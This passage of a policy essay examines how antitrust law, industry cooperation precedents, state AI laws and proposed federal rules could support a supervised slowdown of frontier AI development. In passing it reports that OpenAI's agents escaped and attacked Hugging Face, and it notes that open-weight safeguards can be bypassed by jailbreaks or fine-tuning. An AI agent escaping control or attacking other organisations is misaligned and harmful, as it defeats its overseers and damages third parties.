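A private pact to slow down would probably be illegal, and Congress seems unlikely to order a slowdown soon. The government could instead approve and supervise an agreement among companies. American governments have let competitors cooperate since the First World War, sometimes to raise output and sometimes to cut it. None of the arrangements described here involved AI, so any lessons for an AI slowdown are inferences.

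### Cooperation to produce more

By early 1917, Wright-Martin and Curtiss held the most important American airplane patents. Wright-Martin wanted 5 percent of the price of every plane, and other manufacturers feared lawsuits if they built planes without a license. The army and navy needed planes, so Congress set aside $1 million to buy the patents or seize them with compensation, and a government advisory committee pressed the industry to make a deal.

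That July the manufacturers formed an association whose members could all use one another's patents. Members paid $200 for each plane they built, and most of the money went to Wright-Martin and Curtiss. They made no agreement on prices or on how many planes to build. No agency ran the pool, but the Attorney General advised that it was lawful.

The pool, which was meant to speed up aircraft production, lasted 58 years. In 1972 the Justice Department sued, arguing that the pool slowed research because members had little reason to invent anything if their rivals could use it too. A settlement ended the pool in 1975.

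SEMATECH, a research consortium, began in 1987, when Japanese companies were overtaking American chipmakers. Its 14 American members, including Intel and IBM, worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment but designed and sold their chips separately. A Defense Department research agency oversaw the federal contribution, which Lawfare puts at nearly $1 billion. The 1984 law on joint research protected the members. Federal funding ended in 1996, after the American industry had recovered, and SEMATECH carried on with foreign members.

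The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that SEMATECH's members had cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because they no longer duplicated one another's work. AI companies could set up a similar consortium for safety research under existing law. It would make safety work cheaper but wouldn't slow anyone down, because each company could spend the savings on building stronger models.

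### How section 708 works

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets rivals make "voluntary agreements" that the president initiates. At first the president could give companies immunity for almost anything he asked them to do. In 1975 Congress replaced the immunity with a defense that companies must prove in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020).

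The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* sets out the procedure:

1. **Finding.** The president finds that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programs.
2. **Permission to talk.** The president can delegate the job to a Senate-confirmed official. Before meeting the companies, that official must consult the Attorney General and the FTC and get the Attorney General's approval.
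3. **Drafting.** The official issues procedural rules and chairs the meetings that produce the agreement. The Justice Department and the FTC take part, and the public can usually attend.
4. **Approval.** The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably do the job.
5. **Supervision.** A federal employee attends the meetings held to carry out the agreement, and companies keep records for inspection. The official or the Attorney General can change or end the agreement at any time.
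6. **Expiry.** The agreement ends after five years unless officials approve it again.
7. **Defense.** A company that someone sues or prosecutes must prove that it followed the rules, that the agreement covered what it did, and that the government "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. The defense fails if the company acted in order to break antitrust law.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) let companies that made or distributed medical supplies plan production together, share demand forecasts and decide how to divide scarce goods among the places that needed them. Without the government's involvement, some of this could have looked like dividing up customers, which is illegal per se.

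FEMA kept the final say. Companies generally gave their sensitive data to FEMA rather than to one another, and FEMA was to combine and anonymize the data before passing it on. A company could leave with 15 days' notice.

The agreement took effect in August 2020, three months after FEMA announced the first public meeting, but companies couldn't act on it until FEMA activated a plan for a particular product or task. The first plan, for protective equipment, came into force that December, long after the severe shortages of the spring. FEMA and the Justice Department cleared four more in May 2021, for medical devices, medical gases, test kits and drugs. The agreement was still in force in January 2025, when FEMA (2025) announced a private session for its signatories. It was due to expire that August unless officials renewed it.

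The Trump administration has since used section 708 for nuclear fuel. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Energy Department to seek agreements, and in August the department began recruiting companies for a consortium, according to Nuclear News' *DOE-NE’s newest fuel consortium includes defense from antitrust laws* (2025). The consortium covers the supply chain from uranium mines to reactors. The Justice Department published its first notice on the agreement in December 2025 and approved a revised version in April 2026, according to its *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026).

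The Pentagon is also interested in these agreements. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) quotes Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary of defense, as saying that they would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude." The same administration accuses AI companies of "moat-digging" when they ask for an exemption. One likely reason for the different treatment is that the Pentagon's suppliers would cooperate to produce more.

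### Could section 708 cover an AI slowdown?

The law's wording doesn't rule out an agreement to slow AI development. Until 2009 the law tied agreements among competitors to preparedness programs and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply," according to the legislative notes on CustomsMobile. Congress then replaced that phrase with the broader "national defense," which includes preparing for national emergencies. A president who feared that AI agents would attack power companies or hospitals could argue that slower development gives those institutions time to prepare.

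However, the FTC describes section 708 agreements as a way of "solving production and distribution problems," and both the pandemic and the nuclear fuel agreements were meant to increase supply. A court might decide that the law doesn't cover an agreement to hold back a product.

Politics is a bigger obstacle. Only the president can start the process, and Trump has called pacing a gift to China. The Attorney General would also have to consult the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who is already suspicious of the companies' requests.

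The process might be slow even with a willing president. The pandemic agreement took about seven months from FEMA's first announcement to the first active plan, and the nuclear agreement took about as long from Trump's order to the Justice Department's first notice. OpenAI released at least two generations of its strongest public model in less time. The law lets officials skip some consultation after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure," but by then the harm a slowdown was meant to prevent would have happened.

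The defense covers claims under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The Congressional Research Service thinks it probably wouldn't cover claims under state consumer protection laws. A ChatGPT subscriber might therefore still sue OpenAI, claiming it had misled customers about how fast its models would improve.

The notice period makes the companies' right to leave less of a problem. In the two-company game described earlier, a company that always had enough warning of a rival's racing would lose nothing by trying to pace, because it could start racing too. But 15 days' notice may not be enough for a company that has moved its chips and staff to other work. A notice period also doesn't stop a company from cheating while it remains a member, so government inspectors would have to catch cheating.

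Section 708 would fit some other kinds of AI cooperation better. Schnabel and Crane complain that American companies aren't working together to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models. An agreement to do so would protect the national lead, so it would be much easier to describe as national defense than an agreement to spend that lead.

### Cooperation to produce less

Congress went much further during the Great Depression. Prices had collapsed, and many people blamed "destructive" competition. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let each industry write a code of fair competition, which bound every company in the industry once the president approved it. Companies that followed their code were exempt from antitrust law, and those that broke it could face fines.

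The codes set minimum wages and maximum working hours, and many also restricted prices or output. The first code limited cotton mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. This is perhaps the closest historical parallel to a speed limit on AI, since a mill could own any number of machines but use them only part of the time. An AI developer might similarly keep all its chips but use only some of them to build stronger models.

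The National Recovery Administration, a federal agency, supervised more than 500 codes but relied heavily on industry-dominated committees. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large companies were using the codes against small ones. Many companies also cheated on the codes. The economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian argued in 2004 that the codes and the labor policies that followed them greatly prolonged the Depression. But Gauti Eggertsson argued in 2012 that the codes helped recovery by ending the expectation that prices would keep falling.

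The Supreme Court struck down the system in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), partly because Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to approve codes as law. A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the court rejected a law that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest, calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form." But in 1940 it upheld a revised coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided. An AI law would be more likely to survive in court if it followed the 1940 model, with the planned Standards Authority proposing limits and a government agency deciding.

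**Texas limited oil production for four decades.** Oil belonged to whoever pumped it, so landowners who shared an oilfield each had to pump quickly or lose the oil to a neighbor. Fast pumping also reduced the pressure underground, which made some of the oil unrecoverable. After the discovery of the huge East Texas field in 1930, the price of a barrel fell from about a dollar to as little as ten cents.

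The drillers were in a race that hurt them all, much like the one that AI companies describe. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, responded by setting a production quota for each well. Producers needed no antitrust exemption to obey a state order, but many of them ignored the quotas. The governor sent in the National Guard in 1931, and in 1935 Congress banned interstate shipment of oil produced above a state's quota.

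Quotas on each well gave owners a reason to drill more wells than they needed. A limit on the size of AI training runs might similarly lead companies to do more small runs or put more effort into improving existing models.

Foreign producers were the other weakness. As imports grew in the 1950s, Texas had to cut its output further to support the price. President Eisenhower imposed import quotas in 1959, citing national security. The Texas limits lost their force in 1972, when demand had grown so much that the commission let wells produce at full capacity. So for most of its last 13 years, the domestic slowdown in oil depended on federal limits on imports. An American AI slowdown would have no exact equivalent to those limits. Export controls on chips would come closer than keeping Chinese models out of the American market, which wouldn't stop Chinese developers from catching up.

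### Raisins and the test for state approval

California ran a similar program for raisins. Under a 1933 state law, growers could propose a plan to limit sales of a crop. A state commission had to approve the plan, and the growers then voted on it. The plan for the 1940 crop let growers sell only about 30 percent of their raisins freely. The rest went into pools that a growers' committee controlled. Porter Brown, who grew and packed raisins, sued.

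The Supreme Court upheld California's raisin plan in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), though it assumed the plan would have broken the Sherman Act if growers had arranged it privately. The court reasoned that Congress had meant the act to restrain private companies, not states. Almost all the raisins went to buyers outside California, but that didn't change the result. A later federal program also kept raisins off the market until 2015, when the court ruled that the government couldn't take them from growers without paying.

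The *Parker* ruling is the basis of *state-action immunity*, which protects conduct that a state has chosen as its policy. The court also warned that a state can't protect companies simply by permitting them to break the law. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), it turned that warning into a two-part test. The state must have clearly expressed a policy of restricting competition, and it must actively supervise the companies that carry out the policy.

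California failed the second part in *Midcal*. State law required wine producers to fix the prices at which their wine was resold, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable. Two later cases made the test stricter. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the court held that officials with the power to reject insurers' prices must actually review them. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), it ruled against a state board that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. Practicing dentists controlled the board, so it needed independent supervision like any private group.

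In principle, a state could use this immunity to protect an AI slowdown without waiting for Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California. If California passed a law supporting a slowdown, and state officials reviewed and approved each limit the companies proposed, the companies would have a strong defense against a Sherman Act suit. A law that merely told the companies to agree on a safe speed, or that left the decision to a board of AI executives, would probably fail the test.

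The supervisors would also need to judge whether a limit was necessary and whether companies were obeying it, which is much harder for a training run than for a load of raisins. Congress could override the state law, and a company might try to escape it by moving its work elsewhere. The immunity also doesn't cover a federal program, which would need its own federal law.

### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

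In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's reactors realized that another serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

About every two years, a team of INPO inspectors and experienced staff from other companies visits each plant. The team watches people work, compares this with the industry's best practice, and rates the plant. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but the heads of the companies learn them at a private meeting, where an executive whose plant is near the bottom has to face other executives whose business that plant endangers.

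Reactor owners also face financial pressure. Federal rules require them to carry insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and charges less for plants with good ratings.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine a company or close its plant. The commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had slept in the control room. INPO had criticized the plant for years with too little effect, but its criticism had much more force after the closure. INPO's president sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

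INPO still exists, and the industry's safety record has improved. Unplanned automatic shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. The regulator had also tightened its rules, so the improvement wasn't all due to INPO. Safer plants also ran more of the time, so they produced more electricity.

AI companies have copied parts of this system. METR and the other embedded evaluators already do some of what INPO's inspectors do, and the planned Standards Authority could add common ratings. But AI companies would have more reason than the utilities to keep secrets from an industry inspector, because they compete for the same customers. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory and regulators set their prices, so a plant manager could share a safety method without losing customers. For the same reason, the utilities needed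 little antitrust protection. AI companies also differ from the utilities in that no federal rule makes them insure against a catastrophe.

An accident at one AI company doesn't yet seem to hurt the others. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody shut down Anthropic or Google, and Anthropic's sales kept growing while OpenAI's stalled. The companies would have more reason to police one another if the government made clear that a serious accident at one would stop training at all of them.

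INPO also never slowed the industry down. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licenses for most of a year. That pause applied to every company and did not require anyone's agreement.

### The carmakers and smog

The carmakers' agreement that led to the 1969 federal lawsuit also began as cooperation for the public good. Los Angeles had severe smog, and scientists had traced much of it to car exhaust. In the 1950s the big American carmakers set up a joint research program through their trade association and agreed to share pollution-control patents without charging royalties. No agency supervised them, and they had no antitrust exemption.

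The Justice Department alleged that the carmakers had really agreed not to compete. Under the alleged agreement, no company would gain by inventing a better device, because its rivals could use it for free, and none would install a device until all were ready. In early 1964 the companies told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which meant that 1966 models would need controls. Two months later the carmakers announced that they would fit their own devices to those models.

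The companies settled without admitting anything. They promised to end the arrangement, license their existing pollution-control patents for free, and stop exchanging confidential research on pollution control.

The aircraft manufacturers of 1917 had shared patents too, but their main customer badly wanted more planes. Few car buyers would pay extra for cleaner air that everyone would breathe. Competition therefore gave carmakers only a weak reason to work on pollution, and the agreement removed that reason.

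AI safety has some of the same economics. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers. If AI companies agreed on a common set of precautions, they might also agree, openly or tacitly, that nobody would do more. A supervisor could reduce this danger by treating the common precautions as a minimum and letting companies compete to exceed it.

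The independent manufacturers mattered because they showed that the carmakers could move faster. In an AI slowdown that covered every leading developer, nobody outside it would have comparable models. If the companies claimed that a safeguard was impossible or needed another year, the government would need its own experts, or evaluators with full access, to check the claim.

### What a supervised AI slowdown would share with these cases

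| Feature | Where it mattered | Would an AI slowdown have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A danger that each company creates for the others | Texas oil, nuclear power | Yes, though the companies disagree about its size |
| Something inspectors can count | Barrels of oil, raisins, machine hours | Partly, since they could count chips and large training runs but not progress itself |
| Power over companies that would rather stay out | Recovery codes, oil quotas | Only if a law provided it |
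| A regulator that can act without the industry's consent | Nuclear power | Not yet |
| Protection against foreign rivals | Oil, after 1959 | Partly, through export controls on chips |
| A government that wants the result | Aircraft, pandemic supplies, nuclear fuel | Not under Trump's current policy |

The arrangements that raised output needed little compulsion, because the companies gained by taking part. Congress designed Section 708 mainly for that kind of cooperation. The arrangements that limited output needed enforcement as well as permission, because each producer that complied made cheating more profitable for the others. Texas had state quotas, soldiers and a federal ban, and some producers still sold more oil than their quotas allowed. An antitrust exemption would let AI companies agree to hold back, but it wouldn't make them keep the agreement.

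Large AI training runs should be easier to police than oil production was in Texas in the 1930s. Texas had thousands of producers, whereas the few American frontier developers train their models in huge data centers that are hard to hide. A few dozen inspectors with access to those companies' computing records might be able to enforce a limit on large runs. They would find it harder to detect a better algorithm, which could let a company make faster progress without using more chips.

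A supervised slowdown would also need a way to end. The aircraft pool and the Texas quotas both outlasted the emergencies that produced them, and the companies that benefited had little reason to object. Section 708's five-year limit offers some protection, but five years is a long time in AI. If the slowdown expired after a few months unless officials publicly justified renewing it, the companies would find it harder to turn it into a cartel. The United States would also be committing only a few months of its lead at a time.

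## Would rules that bind every developer remove the penalty for caution?

The Texas oil quotas covered producers who had never agreed to them. A *uniform mandate*, a legal safety requirement that applies equally to every AI developer above a threshold, would likewise cover companies that did not consent.

In the example of a three-month pause, a leader that stopped alone fell two months behind its American rival, but it kept its one-month lead if every American developer stopped. A mandate would preserve that lead by requiring them all to stop. It would also make a company's promise believable, because the company could no longer drop it, as Anthropic did with its own pledge. And it would bind a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated and would never sign a voluntary deal.

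The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem in ice hockey in 1973. Few professionals wore helmets, because a player who wore one when others did not gave up a small advantage and risked looking timid. Many might still have voted in a secret ballot for a rule requiring everyone to wear one. The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979.

Anthropic adopted only a 14-day wait for its own new models, while Amodei recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times treats the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and the race, though Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. Häggström criticizes Amodei for making the longer wait conditional on a guarantee that competitors will do the same, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, whether or not it is ethical.

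### How large would the fine have to be?

A mandate works only if breaking it costs more than obeying it. Suppose the law makes A and B wait 60 days before they use a new model in research, and either can cheat by using it secretly. If B obeys, cheating earns A an extra $1 billion. If B cheats too, A would fall behind by obeying, so cheating is worth $2 billion to A. (This is the original prisoner's dilemma with each point worth $1 billion.)

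Suppose inspectors have a probability p of catching a company that breaks the rules, and a company they catch pays a fine F but keeps what it gained. The average fine for cheating is p × F, so a company does better by obeying when F is greater than the gain divided by p.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the rival obeys | Fine needed whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
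| 25% | $4 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 80% | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

A fine between the two amounts in a given row produces a stag hunt, and a fine above the larger amount removes the need for developers to trust one another.

An $8 billion fine would be about 10 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October. European competition law allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's annual revenue, though that sounds extreme for an American safety law. Better inspection would make a smaller fine sufficient. Raising the chance of detection from 25 to 80 percent cuts the necessary fine from $8 billion to $2.5 billion. If the regulator can also take away whatever the developer gained by cheating, the fine has to exceed only the gain × (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of detection, which comes to $500 million at 80 percent.

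The gains in this example are invented, and the real ones could be much larger. If a company expected cheating to win it a decisive lead worth $500 billion and had a 25 percent chance of being caught, deterring it would take a $2 trillion fine, which is more than Anthropic was worth when it listed. No fine can deter a company that expects to gain so much, so the regulator would need the power to stop the work while it was happening.

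### What the state laws require

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. The California and New York laws are close relatives:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| **Who has the fullest duties** | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
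| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Similar, with a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
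| **Limit on speed** | None | None |

California also protects employees who report serious dangers.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is modeled on the other two laws, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that, unlike the other two, it requires an annual audit of a company's safety practices by an independent third party.

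None of the three laws requires a waiting period or sets a level of capability at which training must stop. They mainly require companies to disclose what they do and, in Illinois, to let an outside party check it. New York came closest to a prohibition. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines.

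California's law could affect the pace of development in one way, by fining a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A voluntary promise to pause therefore becomes enforceable once a company puts it in the framework. But the company can revise the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so a company that expected to reach its limit could raise it first.

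The penalties are also small. With a 25 percent chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $250,000. That may be enough to get a company to publish a safety report, since publishing one costs little and hiding one is embarrassing, but it wouldn't make any company postpone a training run.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei explains why Anthropic supported all three state laws as transparency measures. A few years earlier, it was clear that AI might become dangerous but much less clear how, so detailed rules could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. If companies had to publish their methods and report accidents, lawmakers could use the evidence to write better-targeted rules later.

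OpenAI probably wanted uniform rules. It has long preferred one national standard, and it welcomed New York's law as a step toward one because the law matched California's. A third large state with similar rules brings that standard closer without waiting for Congress. Dougherty also describes the Illinois law as part of a push for a national framework built by the states.

OpenAI and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to support SB 315. They already published safety frameworks and worked with outside evaluators, so the new duties added little work for them, and the law makes less forthcoming rivals adopt the same practices. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a law that slowed them down.

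### Could Congress override the states?

*Preemption* means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 some members of Congress sought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without creating any federal rules to replace it. Amodei publicly opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an order meant to curb state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can override such laws. It has a good case where Congress has not given them that power, though the federal government can still challenge individual state laws in court.

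Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress preempted state laws on frontier AI for three years without limiting the pace of development, states could not limit it during that time either.

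Amodei, by contrast, writes that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mowshowitz agrees on frontier AI, and would let a federal law preempt state laws only on the specific points it already covers. He is more relaxed about preemption on ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

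Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

### Amodei's outline for a federal law

By June 2026 Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. Under his proposal, the government would be able to block the release of a model that failed.

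His November essay extends that power to models a company has not released. It proposes five principles, which Parekh notes would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
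3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** For 60 to 90 days, a company can't use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

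The principles support one another. A company could easily break the speed limit in secret by giving a new model a prohibited task. Evaluators inside the company raise the chance of detection, so a smaller fine would be enough to deter violations. They would still have to decide which tasks the limit covers. Amodei himself notes that companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. Fixing a bug in training software could count as maintenance or as work on the model's successor.

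The speed limit preserves the ranking of rival companies only if it covers every strong model. If it applied only to models that beat all others, company B could build a model equal to company A's and use it in research at once, while A was still waiting. Each company's wait should therefore depend on how much better its new model is than its own previous one.

A capability threshold affects the order differently. If A reaches the threshold a month before B, it has to stop until its safeguards are good enough, and B has to do the same when it gets there. A has lost its lead, so it is still penalized for caution. But B can't overtake it without satisfying the agency first, and A can win the lead back by doing better safety work. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power for capability research because thresholds reward making models safer.

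Lifland disagrees with that choice and would rather cap compute, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over which models are safe enough. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure safety. A cap would also slow companies before they reached a dangerous level, whereas a threshold takes effect only after a test detects that level. Lifland still supports the government's power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

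Lifland likes the waiting period but wants a longer one. His group modeled a 60-to-90-day rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. In that generous scenario, full automation of AI research arrives about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

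In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. A law that only spaced out big training runs would therefore delay these capabilities much less than one that restricted research.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a proposal in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise only as companies proved their safeguards worked. Parekh points out that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Those omissions matter more than the limits themselves, because in a prisoner's dilemma each company gains by breaking a limit that nobody enforces.

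### Who would the rules favor?

The same rules can burden small companies more than large ones. Legal Theory Blog's *He on the Form of an AI Rule* (2026) summarizes a paper by Mingdong He, who finds that under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, compliance costs decline steadily as companies get bigger. AI safety tests could have the same effect. A set of tests that costs $25 million adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 10 percent to the cost of a $250 million one.

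Thresholds answer most of this objection, since California and New York impose their fullest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. But revenue would be a poor threshold for a speed limit, because a start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell would be exempt and could overtake companies that had to wait. A threshold based on a model's capabilities or training compute would close that gap and still exempt companies far behind the frontier.

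A harder objection to answer is that large companies will write the rules for their own benefit. Economists call this *regulatory capture*, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. That argument supports binding rules, but it also supports keeping AI companies from drafting them.

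The danger of capture differs among the five principles. A waiting period mostly burdens companies that already have very strong models, while the power to stop a training run could do much more harm to a challenger. Parekh calls the combination of principles 2 and 5 close to a "license to train," and an agency full of former employees of the leading companies might be slow to grant one. He's paper similarly distinguishes rules that prohibit conduct from rules that license people to act. It accepts licensing for drugs but argues that frontier AI research doesn't qualify. The speed limit looks like a prohibition on conduct, so He's objection probably applies less to it than to the power to stop a training run.

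Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. His outline also omits two protections that an industry designing its own rules would normally request. It leaves states free to set stricter rules, and it does not shield companies that comply from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Both omissions would make the law less favorable to Anthropic, though neither proves that he is disinterested.

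### Can the rules keep up?

Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei wrote in June that the first government steps on AI were "at least a year out of step" with the technology's progress. States are not much faster. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect 18 months later. During those 18 months, OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked another company.

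Fixed thresholds also become outdated. The California law doesn't cover a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can do with the same amount of computing. California's technology department has to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and these take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

Rules that adjust are better than waiting for certainty, because by the time a danger is obvious it may be too late to manage. Amodei's agency could lengthen the waiting period without a new law, although Congress would have to guide the agency's discretion more closely than it did with the Depression-era industry codes. Even a fixed 60-day wait becomes stricter as new models speed up research, because a company gives up more progress by leaving a model unused for that time.

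### What would the rules cost in the race with China?

An American mandate can cover a Chinese company's sales in the United States, but not its research in China. Amodei intends his principles for other countries' laws too, but no other country has to adopt them. So a mandate would let the United States spend its lead but would not lengthen it, and how much of the lead it spends would depend on the rule.

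Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 that common safety proposals would cost the United States about 1 to 2 percent. He reasoned as follows:

- METR and Apollo Research had budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work.
- Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
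- People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the true cost to about 1 percent.
- The next likely demands, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1 percent.

If America has ten times as much compute as China, a 2 percent cost reduces its advantage to about 9.8 times. Alexander considers a tenfold advantage equivalent to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2 percent cost shortens it by only three to six days.

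He adds that the rules might even help. California's law makes companies describe how they protect unreleased model weights, and better security keeps out Chinese spies. Modest rules now could also prevent a minor disaster from leading to much harsher rules later.

The estimate has held up fairly well for testing and disclosure. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $200 million a year in embedded evaluation, which is eight times Alexander's figure for testing but still less than 1 percent of a $25 billion training run. Stronger controls, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, can cost far more.

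**A speed limit delays companies directly.** Alexander's rules make a training run slightly more expensive, which a rich company can afford, but money can't shorten a compulsory 60-day wait. He left deliberate slowdowns out of his estimate because most people who want a pause want China to join it. By Lifland's forecast, the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, which is ten to 20 times the delay from the rules Alexander considered. If Chinese developers kept their pace, that would use a third of a six-month national lead. The delay to the later milestone, three and a half to five months, would use more than half of it. Chinese companies that depend on copying American models would slow down too, so the actual loss should be somewhat smaller.

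Amodei would offset the loss by restricting China's access to chips. Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose, the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security acts. Chips could affect the lead more than the speed limit does. Alexander cites a calculation that selling China advanced American chips could cut the United States' compute advantage to about two to one. By the same conversion as before, a drop from ten to one down to two to one would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Congress would give up less of the lead by passing the speed limit and blocking those chip sales than by doing neither.

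## Can an American open-weight release undo a slowdown?

A speed limit on what American companies build doesn't restrict what they give away. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, it can't take the model back. If one American company published a strong enough model while the others held back, Chinese developers could skip months of work.

How much Chinese developers would gain from an American open-weight release depends on the models they already have. The American open-weight models published in 2025 and 2026 were mostly weaker than China's own, so they gave Chinese developers little. Releasing the weights of one of the best closed American models could eliminate most of the national lead.

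### What a release gives away

An open-weight release most obviously gives a foreign developer a working model, which it can use immediately and keep training. The model's built-in safeguards don't prevent this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can bypass them with jailbreaks or *fine-tuning*, a round of extra training. DeepSeek built on American weights in January 2025, when it trained versions of Meta's Llama on the outputs of its own R1 model and published the results.

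The developer can also have the downloaded model write millions of worked answers as training data for another model. This is distillation, but the model's maker has no account to close. A license can forbid it, but the ban has little effect in practice. Meta's license for Muse Spark Open, its strongest open model, also covers the model's outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, finds it unclear whether people can safely use those outputs as training data, and expects Meta to act only against egregious violations.

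Companies may also publish some of their methods with a model. Muse Spark Open came with code that made it run 3 percent faster on one type of AMD chip, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Code like that helps rivals only a little. A better training method could help them much more, because it could improve every model they build afterwards, even if the model it came with was mediocre.

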